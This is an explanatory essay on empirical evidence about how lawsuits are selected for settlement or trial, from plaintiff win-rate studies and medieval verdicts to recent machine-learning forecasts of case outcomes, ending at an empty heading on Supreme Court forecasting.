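Courts rarely learn what the parties offered each other or how they rated their own chances, but they record how many suits people file, how many go to trial and who wins. Most researchers who have tested the economic models have had to work with those figures, especially the plaintiff win rate.

### Looking for 50%

Priest and Klein tested their own theory early on, using litigation records from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Many of the win rates there differed from 50%, and Klerman and Lee report that Priest and Klein attributed many of the differences to unequal stakes. That is plausible for malpractice suits, which put a doctor's reputation at risk. But the explanation is hard to refute, because researchers rarely have a measure of stakes and unequal stakes could account for a win rate either above or below 50%.

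Theodore Eisenberg, a law professor at Cornell, ran a stricter test in 1990. If plaintiffs had an even chance in every tried case, a federal district with 100 trials would record between 40 and 60 plaintiff wins about 96% of the time, and win rates across many districts would follow a binomial distribution centered on 50%. Eisenberg compared this distribution with the actual win rates in federal courts, by district and type of case. They did not match, and according to *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018), he concluded that researchers should reject the 50% limit. He still accepted that trials are a selected group of disputes.

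Nearly all later studies have also found rates other than 50%. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato reported that plaintiffs won about 80% of Japanese judgments over deaths in car crashes. *Inside Post-Socialist Courts* (Dimitrova-Grajzl, Grajzl and Zajc, 2014) is an exception. It studied damages claims between Slovenian companies and other organisations, and found that plaintiffs won 47% of the 91 cases that ended in a judgment. With so few judgments, that rate is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but also from 40%.

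None of this is strong evidence against Priest and Klein's model, because the model predicts a 50% win rate only when the stakes are equal for both sides and the parties rarely misjudge a case. A better test is whether win rates get closer to 50% where trials are rarer.

### Win rates where trials are rare

In *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1993; journal version 1995), the economist Joel Waldfogel made that comparison across types of case and across judges in the US federal courts, and found strong evidence of the predicted relationship. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where about 10% of cases went to trial, but far more or far less than half where many did. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because among caseloads of similar size it should make win rates most erratic in the groups with the fewest trials.

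Waldfogel also used the trial and win rates to estimate three quantities in Priest and Klein's model that nobody had recorded: where the decision standard lies among the disputes, how large the parties' errors are, and how unequal their stakes are. Any set of values for these implies a trial rate and a win rate, so Waldfogel searched for the values that best reproduced the rates of actual judges. The results led Waldfogel to infer that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, that defendants had more at stake in tort cases (suits over injuries and other wrongs), and that tort outcomes were the hardest to predict.

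These estimates are reliable only if the model behind them is. A low win rate in tort cases could mean that defendants have more to lose, or that they know how careful they were and settle the cases they expect to lose. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes*, tried to address this problem by gathering separate evidence on the three unknowns and comparing it with the model's estimates. The model fitted four of their six types of case.

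In 1998 Waldfogel tested two competing explanations of trials. If one side knows more, its win rate should rise towards 100% as other cases drop out, whereas in Priest and Klein's model the rate moves towards 50%. Waldfogel compared judgments from early and late stages of litigation and found that the plaintiff win rate was clearly closer to 50% in the late ones. Part of this difference may arise because many early rulings can only favour one side. A default judgment is always a win for the plaintiff, and a ruling that dismisses the whole suit is always a win for the defendant.

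In a 1996 study, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller collected win rates for many types of case and used regressions to see which features, including the parties' stakes, were associated with departures from 50%. Plaintiffs won 3.8 percentage points less often where the defendant had more at stake. The direction of this effect is consistent with the asymmetric stakes hypothesis, but the effect is small, and a gap that large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time even if stakes made no difference.

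Most of the other features they tested also had significant explanatory power, including one side having better information, conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients, and disputes about the amount of damages instead of who was at fault. For example, if the van company admits that its driver was careless but thinks a broken wrist is worth $30,000 and not $90,000, the injured driver will almost certainly win at trial. A database will then record a plaintiff's victory in a case where nobody disputed liability.

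### Weak suits in recessions

All these studies compare groups of cases that may differ in many unrecorded ways. *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation* (Siegelman and Donohue, 1995) uses data from 1977 to 1988 and relies on the business cycle, which changes the mix of disputes from outside the courts.

Suppose a worker believes her employer fired her because of her race, and suing would cost her $15,000. If she finds a new job in six months, she has lost perhaps $25,000 in pay, and the suit is worth filing only if her chance of winning is above 60%. In a recession, finding a job may take her a year. She would then lose $50,000, and the suit would be worth filing if her chance of winning were above 30%. More people sue in recessions, and the extra suits are weaker on average.

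If the no inferences hypothesis were true, the extra weak suits filed in recessions would not affect the win rate. They would settle or otherwise end before judgment, leaving courts to decide the same sort of close cases as in good times. Siegelman and Donohue found that suits filed in recessions were more likely to settle, which fits the idea of selection. But plaintiffs were also less likely to win the suits that reached judgment, because settlement had removed only some of the weak ones.

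The hypothesis also holds that a change in the people who decide cases has no effect on the win rate, so the results would still count against it if recessions changed judges and juries as well as plaintiffs. Jurors who fear for their own jobs, for example, may have less sympathy for others. A shift in the two sides' relative stakes could reconcile the results with the hypothesis, since stakes can change the win rate even in Priest and Klein's limit. But Siegelman and Donohue found that neither changes in stakes over the business cycle nor changes in the types of suit could explain the results.

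Klerman and Lee know of no other article that directly tests the no inferences hypothesis, though they note many studies finding that outcomes vary with a judge's race, gender or appointing president. The size of the recession effect may be specific to its period. In a later chapter, Donohue and Siegelman report that the link between win rates and the business cycle changed, which they connect to legal changes that made back pay a less important part of damages. One would expect this if back pay drew weak suits into court during recessions.

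### Who decides to sue

Recessions affect who files a suit, a stage that most of the models skip. Eisenberg and the economist Henry Farber studied that stage in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1996). They started from the finding that most people do not sue when they could. Fewer than 10% of victims of medical malpractice or defective products take legal action. Eisenberg and Farber proposed that people differ widely in how much they mind litigation, including its stress and confrontation, and that the people who sue are those who mind it least. Companies differ less from one another because they have to think mainly about money.

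A made-up example shows why the spread matters. Suppose a claim has an expected value of $20,000 before costs. The full cost of suing, including stress, averages $25,000 for both companies and individuals, but it is spread evenly between $15,000 and $35,000 for companies and between zero and $50,000 for individuals. Only those with costs below $20,000 will sue. Their costs average $17,500 for companies and $10,000 for individuals. If the claim were worth only $10,000, a fifth of individuals would still sue, but no companies would. Individual plaintiffs should therefore go to trial more often and win less often, even though the average cost of suing is the same for both groups.

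Eisenberg and Farber tested this on 218,120 suits filed in federal court between July 1986 and September 1994. All were *diversity* cases, which are disputes under state law between parties from different states. They left out personal injury suits, which companies almost never bring.

| Plaintiff | Share of resolved suits tried to a verdict | Plaintiff win rate, all judgments | Plaintiff win rate at trial |
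|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 4.1% | 60.8% | 58.6% |
| Company | 3.0% | 83.6% | 64.8% |

Both predictions hold in these raw figures. When Eisenberg and Farber controlled for case type and pending suits, individual plaintiffs were about 9% more likely than companies to go to trial, while whether the defendant was an individual or a company made no significant difference. This supports the idea that selection happens when someone decides to sue, because defendants do not choose to be in court.

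The evidence on winning is weaker. Individuals also did worse than companies as defendants, so they may simply have had worse lawyers. The gap at trial shrank to about four percentage points with controls and was not statistically significant among suits filed by 1990.

The difference in win rates between individuals and companies is 23 points across all judgments but only 6 points at trial. Win rates also vary less across types of case at trial. Plaintiffs won from 28% of all judgments in product liability suits to 99% in foreclosures, but the range at trial was 44% to 69%. Selection for trial seems to remove much, but not all, of the difference between strong and weak kinds of claim, as the recession study also suggests.

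### Courts where few disputes settle

Most of this evidence comes from American courts, where settlement rates are high. Chang and Hubbard ran the test in Taiwan, where fewer than a quarter of lawsuits settle. They used 476,709 cases that ended between 2010 and 2015, and plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in about 85% of those that did not settle. Chang and Hubbard preferred the estimates that left out debt collection because debt suits there so often end in default.

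They grouped the cases by region, level of court, procedure and subject, and compared each group's settlement rate with its win rate. Win rates were closer to 50% in groups that settled more. When they excluded debt cases, a settlement rate ten percentage points higher went with a win rate about one percentage point closer to 50%. They found no such relationship among claims above $75,000. A 2017 study by Cui and Wang found a similar pattern in suits against Chinese government agencies. Plaintiffs usually won less than half the time, and they won more often where fewer suits reached a ruling.

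Chang and Hubbard read their results as some support for Priest and Klein and as a rejection of models in which only one side has private information. The rejection seems too strong. If defendants who know they are in the wrong settle, and the rest go to judgment, the plaintiffs' win rate will fall from a high starting point towards 50%, and will drop below 50% only when a great many have settled. Few groups of Taiwanese cases have settlement rates high enough to show which model is right.

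Another of Chang and Hubbard's findings is harder to fit to Priest and Klein's model. Taiwan charges a filing fee of about 1% of the sum claimed, which gives plaintiffs a reason not to exaggerate and makes the sum an unusually good measure of the amount in dispute. Larger claims settled less often, as the model predicts, so their win rates should have been further from 50%, but they were closer. Chang and Hubbard offer an explanation that they credit to Klerman. If a lawyer charges $2,000, a suit for $3,000 is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above two thirds, whereas for a suit for $30,000 a chance of 7% is enough. Small claims that reach court are therefore mostly strong, and large claims are more mixed. The same reasoning should apply to appeals, but the pattern did not appear there. If the explanation is right, the decision to sue can move a win rate towards 50% even without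 any effect from settlement.

### The fall in the federal win rate

Win rates can also change over time, as they did in the US federal courts. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *What's Happening in Federal Court?*, examined every federal civil case that closed between 1980 and mid-2017 with a recorded winner, at trial or on a motion. Plaintiffs won almost 70% of these cases in the third quarter of 1985. The rate then fell almost continuously for ten years, and by 2017 it was about 30%.

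Part of the decline came from a change in the kinds of case that courts decided. In 1985 more than a quarter of the judgments came from suits by the government to recover overpaid veterans' benefits, and the government won nearly all of them. By 1994 those suits had almost disappeared. If the government won every one, plaintiffs won about 60% of the other 1985 judgments, so losing these suits would have lowered the overall rate by around ten points. An outcome predictor trained on the 1985 judgments without data on the type of suit would have learned mostly how often the government won these suits.

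Lahav and Siegelman used a price-index method to separate changes in the mix of cases from changes in win rates within each type of case. Economists use this kind of method to separate rising prices from changing shopping habits. With the mix held constant, the win rate still fell by about a fifth, or 14 points from a starting rate of 70%. That is 40% of the total drop, and the changing mix accounts for the other 60%.

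Lahav and Siegelman found no satisfactory explanation for the 14 points. Neither a shift of cases to regions where plaintiffs do worse nor a rise in plaintiffs suing without a lawyer could fully explain the ten-year fall, which remained after they controlled for both. A change in one area of law would not be enough either, because the win rate was lower in 2016 than in 1985 in 25 of the 28 largest types of case, including copyright, car accidents and insurance, which have little law in common.

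Judges might have become less friendly to plaintiffs. Lahav and Siegelman doubt that this could by itself produce a steady ten-year decline, because lawyers would notice, stop bringing marginal suits and accept lower settlements in others, and the win rate in the cases left for judgment might barely move. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out a change in judges. Lawyers may take years to notice a trend, and the recession study suggests that even when the parties do adjust, they offset only part of a change.

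### When the rule for filing changes

The US Supreme Court made it harder to start a federal lawsuit in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Judges had generally let a complaint go forward if any set of facts could have supported it. After the rulings, a complaint had to allege facts that made the claim plausible. Researchers wanted to know how many plaintiffs this had shut out, and the obvious method was to compare how often judges granted motions to dismiss before and after.

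A made-up example shows how that comparison can fail. Suppose that before the rulings defendants filed 100 motions to dismiss and judges granted 50. Under the new standard judges would grant 70 of the same 100. But 20 of the plaintiffs who would now lose decide not to sue and another 10 accept small settlements, so defendants file only 70 of those motions and judges grant 40. Defendants, encouraged by the new standard, also file 50 motions against stronger complaints, and judges grant 15. Judges have now granted 55 of 120 motions, so the grant rate has dropped from 50% to 46%, although the law has become tougher on plaintiffs and fewer of them get past this stage.

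The effect on win rates is just as hard to predict. The suits that survive are stronger on average, so plaintiffs may win more of the later rulings. Whether the overall win rate rises or falls could depend on whether the database counts a dismissal as a win for the defendant.

In 2013, William Hubbard analysed *Twombly* with graphs based on Priest and Klein's model. Gelbach's 2012 note, *Locking the Doors to Discovery?*, used a new method of allowing for selection. (Discovery is the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, and a plaintiff whose suit is dismissed never gets there.) Lahav and Siegelman note that these studies did not look at win rates. Researchers can partly avoid the selection problem by studying only suits already on file on the day of a ruling, because those plaintiffs chose to sue under the old rule. Defendants in those suits could still respond by filing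 more motions or offering less to settle.

### What a win rate leaves out

A court can have a plaintiff win rate of 50% even if none of its tried cases were close. In the earlier examples, plaintiffs won 20% of trials when the van companies knew the odds and 80% when the plaintiffs knew them. A court that heard equal numbers of both would have a win rate of 50%. An outcome predictor could do well in that court if it could tell the two groups apart, but no predictor could do much better than chance in a court where every case had even odds.

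Researchers mostly guess at the stakes, usually by type of case, for example by assuming that malpractice defendants have more to lose. Doctors also know more than their patients about what happened in the operating room, so a low win rate in malpractice trials fits both the asymmetric stakes hypothesis and the models of private information. Taiwan's filing fees reveal how much a plaintiff is asking for, but not what else either side stands to lose. Gelbach showed that Priest and Klein's model can fit almost any combination of trial rate and win rate when researchers have this much freedom to choose the quantities they can't observe.

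Win rates leave out settled disputes. In Eisenberg and Farber's data, 74.4% of the cases that ended without a trial verdict had no recorded winner, mostly because the parties had settled or the plaintiff had given up. Eisenberg and Farber explicitly assumed that these cases were otherwise like the ones with a winner. Their 60.8% win rate for individual plaintiffs reflects the strength of individuals' suits in general only if that assumption holds. Testing the fifty-percent bias hypothesis also requires some evidence of how the settled disputes would have ended.

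## Studies that compare settled and tried disputes

Very few studies have evidence of how settled disputes would have ended, because a court has no reason to decide who was right once it learns of a settlement. *Settlement out of Court* (1983), an early study of malpractice claims, pointed out that the claims that reached a verdict can't be used to infer what verdicts the settled claims would have received. Linda Stanley and Don Coursey avoided this problem in a 1990 experiment, where they could observe the settled disputes too. For real disputes, researchers have had to find unusual records.

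### Malpractice files

Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, used the files of five malpractice insurers, which keep a file on a claim whether it is paid, tried or dropped. They obtained clinical judgments on 1,452 closed claims, so they had an opinion on whether the doctor had made an error even where no court had considered the question.

Malpractice claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and those that did not went to trial 23% of the time. Klerman and Lee think this comparison may be the best test of whether trials are a random sample of disputes. At these rates, if half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of the claims that reached trial would involve one. A model that learned about malpractice from trials would then learn that most claims involve no error.

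The difference between settled and tried claims is probably larger than those two figures suggest, because many untried claims end without a settlement. According to CRICO's *Legal Report Rational Court Results for Med mal*, Studdert's research also showed that claims involving medical errors usually led to a payment and claims without them usually did not. If so, most untried claims with errors settled, while patients dropped many of those without errors.

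Researchers used to disagree about whether the merits of a malpractice claim affect settlement. *What We Know About Malpractice Settlements* describes two decades of research which found that the strength of the claim drives the settlement. It contrasts this work with the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which concluded in 1996 that the merits had no bearing on whether a claim settled and called the process "an expensive sideshow". According to a review published by the Cato Institute, typically 85% to 90% of claims with strong evidence of negligence settle, compared with 40% to 65% of toss-ups, which also settle for much less.

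An expert's opinion that a doctor made an error is not a forecast of the verdict, because the jury may believe the doctor's expert witness or decide that the patient would have been harmed anyway. Studdert and Mello found that payment and merit were more likely to disagree in claims that the reviewers considered close calls. Insurers and juries may often get close cases wrong, or the reviewers may have been wrong. Insurers' files also leave out most injured patients, because a file begins only when a patient complains and most never do.

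### Verdicts in settled prosecutions

In thirteenth-century England, victims or their relatives prosecuted many crimes and could accept payment to drop the case. For a few decades, judges collected verdicts even in these settled cases.

In Bedfordshire in 1247, John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him after he caught them fishing without permission. By the time the royal judges arrived, the parties had settled and John no longer wanted to prosecute. The judges still asked the jurors what had happened. They did not need John's evidence because the jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts. The jurors reported that Ivo had struck John on the head with a hatchet, tied him up and passed him off as a thief. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money, in addition to whatever he had given John.

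After 1239, judges regularly took verdicts in cases that prosecutors did not pursue. Defendants went on settling for a while, partly because the policy was new and unannounced, and partly because judges took verdicts in only about 60% of these cases. *The Selection of 13th-Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman 2012) uses the cases from 1239 to 1263. The table covers the 240 for which the records show both the verdict and how the prosecution ended. "Partly guilty" means guilty of a lesser offence or of only some of the charges.

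| How the prosecution ended | Cases | Guilty as charged | Partly guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped without settlement | 57 | 21% | 5% | 74% |
| Settled | 60 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Tried | 123 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

The strong cases settled, as they did in malpractice, while prosecutors mostly dropped the weak cases and the cases in between went to trial. The guilty share was 82% in settled cases and 37% in tried cases. Klerman and Lee's 2025 review reverses these figures, which would make Klerman's study contradict the malpractice study. If Klerman had been unable to tell dropped cases from settled ones, as users of modern dockets often are, the guilty share in the combined group would have been 52%, and the difference from tried cases would have shrunk from 45 percentage points to 15.

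The theft cases show that judgments alone can mislead. Juries convicted 56% of the theft defendants who went to trial. Defendants probably had more at stake than prosecutors, because the fine went to the king and not the prosecutor. The asymmetric stakes hypothesis therefore predicts a conviction rate below 50%, and a researcher who had only the tried cases would have counted them as evidence against it. But 75% of the theft defendants who settled were guilty, so selection had lowered the conviction rate at trial, as the hypothesis predicts. The samples are small, and Klerman could not make the comparison for homicide because no homicide cases had settled.

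The weakest point in the evidence is the missing verdicts. Klerman found 128 cases that definitely settled, but 68 of them have no recorded verdict. If all 68 defendants were innocent, only 38% of settling defendants were guilty as charged, and the difference from tried cases disappears. Klerman thinks it unlikely that all 68 were innocent, since clerks reliably recorded innocent verdicts when a case had been dropped. Judges may not have bothered to ask for a verdict on a defendant they were already going to fine for settling. That seems a reasonable guess, though nobody knows why the verdicts are missing.

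The jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman answers that this would be rational only if guilty defendants really did settle more often, which is the selection effect itself. That only partly answers the objection, because jurors could have exaggerated a small real difference. He also argues that historians would expect the opposite bias. Juries of the period often acquitted people they thought the law treated too harshly, and judges treated people who had settled more harshly than most of the population thought fair.

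These verdicts measure guilt as the neighbours saw it, sometimes based on reputation and rumour. They leave out what each side paid or stood to lose, and any quarrel the parties settled before it reached the county court.

### Settlement sums in New York

New York City lawyers file confidential closing statements that give the sum paid in each settlement. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used these statements to compare 246,540 settlements with 3,849 decided cases. The average settlement was $89,168, and the average judgment, counting a loss as zero, was $92,534.

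Plaintiffs won only 29% of the decided cases and received nothing in the rest, whereas every settlement pays something. To compare awards with settlements, Helland and colleagues multiplied each award by the 29% chance of winning. An award of $100,000 becomes an expected award of $29,000, roughly what the claim was worth before anyone knew the verdict. They found that expected awards and settlements had remarkably similar distributions. The table applies the same multiplication to the percentiles they published.

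| | Settlements | Expected awards |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| 25th percentile | $4,800 | $2,900 |
| Median | $12,000 | $8,800 |
| 75th percentile | $37,500 | $43,500 |
| 90th percentile | $125,000 | $193,700 |
| Average | $89,200 | $92,500 |

The averages are very close, but the other figures in the table match less well. The median settlement is about a third higher than the median expected award, and at the 90th percentile the settlement is about a third lower. Formal tests reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. Helland and colleagues attribute this mainly to settlements clustering at round numbers such as $25,000, but settlements also appear less spread out in the table. The match between the averages is partly luck. A few enormous awards dominate the 3,849 judgments, so their average has a standard error of about $10,000, and a true difference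 of 10% or 20% in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

The expected awards also rely on the assumption that plaintiffs have the same 29% chance of winning whatever the size of the claim. The statements can't be used to check this, because nobody knows what the losing plaintiffs would have been awarded. The comparison leaves out 38,532 claims that clients abandoned. Counting those as settlements of $0 would lower the average settlement to about $77,000. Helland and colleagues argue against doing so, because abandoned claims probably turned out to be very weak. That is a fair reason to exclude them from the average, but it also means that weak claims were leaving before judgment.

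The standard models all predict some selection, so they need replacing if there really is none. Helland and colleagues offer a simple alternative in which the parties agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning and disagree only about the size of the award. Each side's error and the cost of a trial are proportional to the award. Suppose both sides put the chance at 30% and each expects a trial to cost it 10% of the award it has in mind. The plaintiff will then accept 20% of her estimate and the defendant will pay up to 40% of his, so they go to trial only if her estimate is more than double his. Because the errors are proportional to the award, this is equally likely for claims of every size, and large and small claims reach trial equally often.

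Helland and colleagues then show that the older models can also be made to fit. The screening model, for example, fits if the plaintiff is the better-informed side in half the cases and the defendant in the other half, because the two biases then cancel. They do the same for the Priest-Klein model using Gelbach's reduced form. They prefer their own model because it needs the fewest assumptions. But one of those assumptions, that the parties never disagree about who would win, rules out the kind of selection found in the malpractice files and the medieval verdicts.

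The New York figures are consistent with those two studies, because a claim's value depends on both its strength and its size. Suppose the settled claims had a 60% chance of winning $50,000 and the tried claims had a 30% chance of winning $100,000. Both would be worth $30,000, even though the settled claims were twice as likely to succeed. Helland and colleagues mention that bargaining could also hide a difference, since larger claims might settle more often but for less than they are worth, because defendants are the tougher negotiators. The New York evidence is some reason to think that judgments reflect what claims are worth on average, but it is much weaker evidence about how often plaintiffs deserve to win.

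### Stakes in the Tax Court

The United States Tax Court, where taxpayers challenge the Internal Revenue Service, keeps records of the cases that settle. Lederman (1999), in *Which Cases Go to Trial?*, used these records to compare settled and tried cases on features such as the amount at stake and the decade the judge was appointed. Cases with more at stake were more likely to go to trial.

Priest and Klein's trial condition predicts this. In the earlier example with a $90,000 award, the parties went to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differed by more than 33 percentage points. If the award were $900,000 and the costs stayed the same, a gap of just over three points would be enough. Costs rise with the stakes, but usually less than proportionally. The prediction can fail if people are cautious about large sums, since a taxpayer who could lose a house may prefer a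 known bill to the risk of a trial.

Lederman's comparison has no measure of merit, because a settled tax case has no verdict. Lederman and Hrung (2006), in *Do Attorneys Do Their Clients Justice?*, came closer to one by recording the share of the disputed tax that the IRS recovered in each of a random sample of settled and tried Tax Court cases. This puts both kinds of case on a single scale. In settled cases, though, the share still reflects what the parties agreed to, and a taxpayer without a lawyer may agree to pay more than a judge would have ordered.

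*Do U.S. Tax Court Judge Attributes Affect Corporate Tax Dispute Outcomes?* reports that corporate cases were more likely to settle when the judge was conservative, had worked in private practice or had served longer on the court. An outcome predictor that compares judges by their decisions would therefore be comparing different selections of cases, even if the court assigned each judge the same mix.

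### Merit and money

Of the four comparisons, only the malpractice and medieval studies measure how strong the settled cases were, and in both the stronger cases settled. But doctors and medieval defendants both plausibly had more to lose than their accusers and knew more about what had happened. The economic models predict the reverse where the plaintiff has more to lose or knows more, as a patent owner may, and none of the four studies covers such a field. Raising a forecast to allow for strong cases that settled is therefore reasonable for a malpractice patient, but could make a patent owner's forecast less accurate.

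The evidence on the size of claims is mixed. Larger disputes went to trial more often in the Tax Court, and larger claims settled less often in Taiwan, but in New York the sums hardly differed between settled and tried cases. Different measures may explain some of this variation, because Lederman looked at the amount in dispute, while Helland and colleagues looked at what plaintiffs received or could expect to receive. A field could easily show a strong selection effect on one measure and none on the other.

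## Forecasts of pending cases as a test of selection

Priest and Klein's model is about the chances each side saw before trial. A 50% win rate doesn't reveal those chances, since it can occur when every case was evenly balanced or when half were certain wins and half certain losses. Two studies from 2026 try to get closer to those chances. Each trains an outcome predictor on past cases, uses it to forecast later ones from documents that existed before the outcome, and examines how uncertain the forecasts were.

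The method needs *calibrated* forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. If the model is also well informed, its forecasts could be used to tell the two courts apart. They would cluster around 50% in the court of toss-ups and near 0% and 100% in the other court.

Calibration alone does not show how close the cases are. Suppose a forecaster knows only that plaintiffs in the second court win half the time, and so puts every case at 50%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet they make every case look like a toss-up when the outcomes are in fact certain. A forecast of 50% can mean that the case is close or that the forecaster knows little about it, and a model working from public documents usually has less information than the parties do.

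### Ordinary lawsuits

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, by Sandro Lera and three colleagues, covers 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts in 12 US states. The case files contain 835,190 filings and court orders. A language model summarised each document and answered a fixed list of questions about it, such as what kind of party was suing and whether a motion was pending. An outcome predictor then used this information to estimate the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Most earlier predictors chose only between a win and a loss, so they could not predict settlements.

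The predictor makes a new forecast whenever a document arrives. If our injured driver sued, it would make one forecast after her complaint, another after the van company's answer, and so on, each time using only what was already on file. Many earlier models instead read facts that the court had written up along with its decision. The predictor's most useful input was the plaintiffs' win rate in the most similar earlier cases. This is close to the nearest-neighbour method researchers used on Canadian tax disputes in the 1970s.

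Lera and colleagues trained the predictor on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the 20% that began latest. It picked the right outcome for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. These figures count documents, so a case with forty filings counts ten times as much as a case with four. Accuracy dropped to 54% in a harder test, where the training and test cases came from different states.

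The predictor did far better when it was confident. When it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave more than a 90% chance of losing, it was right 95% of the time. But only about one document in twenty got a forecast that confident. The outcomes of a small minority of lawsuits are therefore nearly certain from the public record alone.

### Measuring uncertainty

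To compare cases, Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its *entropy*, which is zero when the forecast puts all the probability on one outcome and grows as the probability spreads out. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the predictor gives our driver a 70% chance of settling, a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. The three products are −0.25, −0.32 and −0.23, so the entropy is 0.80. The table compares this with simpler forecasts.

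| Settlement | Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff loses | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |

The two forecasts with an entropy of 0.69 describe very different disputes. In one, the plaintiff either settles or wins, so the plaintiff clearly has the better case. In the other, the parties will certainly get a ruling, and each side is equally likely to win. In Priest and Klein's model, the first is a clear case and the second is the closest case possible, because closeness depends only on how likely each side is to win if the court decides. Entropy over three outcomes also depends on whether the parties will settle.

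With that limitation, tort cases were the most predictable by this measure, and state cases were more predictable than federal ones. Disputes over intellectual property, real estate and business matters were the least predictable, as were cases with a company on either side. The result for torts is the opposite of Waldfogel's, who inferred from trial rates and win rates that tort outcomes were the hardest to predict. Lera and colleagues point out that Waldfogel was estimating the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while they measured a model's uncertainty in all filed cases. Both results could be right, because a few hard cases could make up most of the trials even if most injury suits are routine.

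To investigate whether the remaining uncertainty is in the law or only in the model, Lera and colleagues compared the full predictor with a simpler one that used basic facts such as the court, the type of case and the stage it had reached. In the most predictable fifteenth of the documents, the two rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full predictor was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the least predictable fifteenth, they disagreed on 45% of documents, and in those disagreements they were right about equally often. So the extra information helped least where the forecast was most uncertain. This could be because the law doesn't settle those cases, or because the decisive facts, such as what a witness will say, never reach the court file. Lera and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

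### Uncertain cases last longer

Entropy averaged about 0.77 for documents filed at the start of a case and about 0.88 for the latest ones. The average rose because only long cases have late documents, and those cases were already harder to forecast when they began, not because lawsuits become harder to forecast as they go on. When Lera and colleagues compared cases with the same final number of documents, the rise disappeared and entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

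Lera and colleagues interpret this as Priest and Klein's selection effect operating throughout a lawsuit. Cases with a clear outcome end early, by settlement, default or dismissal, and those still pending after several years are mostly cases whose outcome was uncertain from the beginning. If this is right, opinions written late in a lawsuit come from a more uncertain group of cases than opinions written early, and a model trained on both learns from two groups of cases that were selected differently.

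The finding fits the theory, but the complexity of long cases could also explain it. Long cases often involve many claims and parties, which could make the outcome harder for a model to predict even if the lawyers on both sides knew who was going to win. The sample also leaves out cases that were still pending, so the test group, made up of the most recently filed cases, probably contains too few long ones.

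It is more surprising that additional filings didn't improve the forecasts. Economists often describe litigation as a process in which each side learns about the other's case until they agree on its value. The parties may well have been learning from documents they exchanged but never filed, while the public record of a hard case stayed about as ambiguous as before.

### Where the settlements are

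If Priest and Klein are right, clear cases should settle and uncertain ones should be more likely to reach a ruling. But Lera and colleagues found that about a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate entropy and fell to about a third for the least predictable documents.

Part of this pattern comes from how Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty. Entropy is highest when a forecast gives each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. If the forecasts are calibrated, about a third of such cases will settle, whatever the parties think of each other's arguments, so the right-hand end of the curve provides almost no evidence about bargaining. At the other end, nearly all the very confident forecasts were of a win or a loss, because the predictor was seldom almost certain that a case would settle. Accurate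 forecasts of wins and losses would therefore produce a low settlement rate in that group. Lera and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest measuring only the uncertainty between a win and a loss, which would also separate the two forecasts with an entropy of 0.69.

Still, many lawsuits with a foreseeable winner evidently ended in a ruling, although the models predict that they would settle. Lera and colleagues think many of these cases never became real contests. A debtor who is certain to lose may simply default, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless complaint before the defendant has any reason to offer money. The economic models assume that both parties are prepared to litigate, but in these cases one side effectively does not take part. The explanation fits the many defaults in Taiwanese debt cases, but it can't be tested with the study's data, which group defaults, dismissals, summary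 judgments and trials into the same two categories. Lera and colleagues suggest that the theory include the option of not contesting a claim.

The way Lera and colleagues recorded outcomes is another possible explanation. They could recognise a settlement only if it was labelled as one in the file, and they counted other final dismissals as losses for the plaintiff. If our driver settled for $45,000 and the docket showed only a dismissal, they would count her case as a loss.

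This probably affected many cases. The study recorded 34% of its cases as settled, 44% as lost by the plaintiff and 22% as won. If the true settlement rate were two-thirds, as Eisenberg and Lanvers found in their two federal districts, about three quarters of the recorded losses would really be settlements. That share is probably too high for a sample that includes state courts, which hear many small claims against people without lawyers, but even half of it would matter. Using the official outcome codes instead would not have solved the problem. When Hadfield checked the federal codes for 2000 against the dockets, error rates reached 70% in the most ambiguous categories.

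The miscoding particularly weakens the finding about clear cases. Some of the suits that the predictor confidently and "correctly" forecast as losses may have ended with the defendant paying. Those would be clear cases that settled, as Priest and Klein predicted, but the study would have counted them as evidence against that prediction. The errors also affect later forecasts. Our driver's payment would go into the records as a loss, which would slightly lower the next injured driver's predicted chance of winning. The 95% accuracy for confident forecasts of a loss is therefore best understood as accuracy in predicting how the docket will end.

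### Forecasting the Supreme Court

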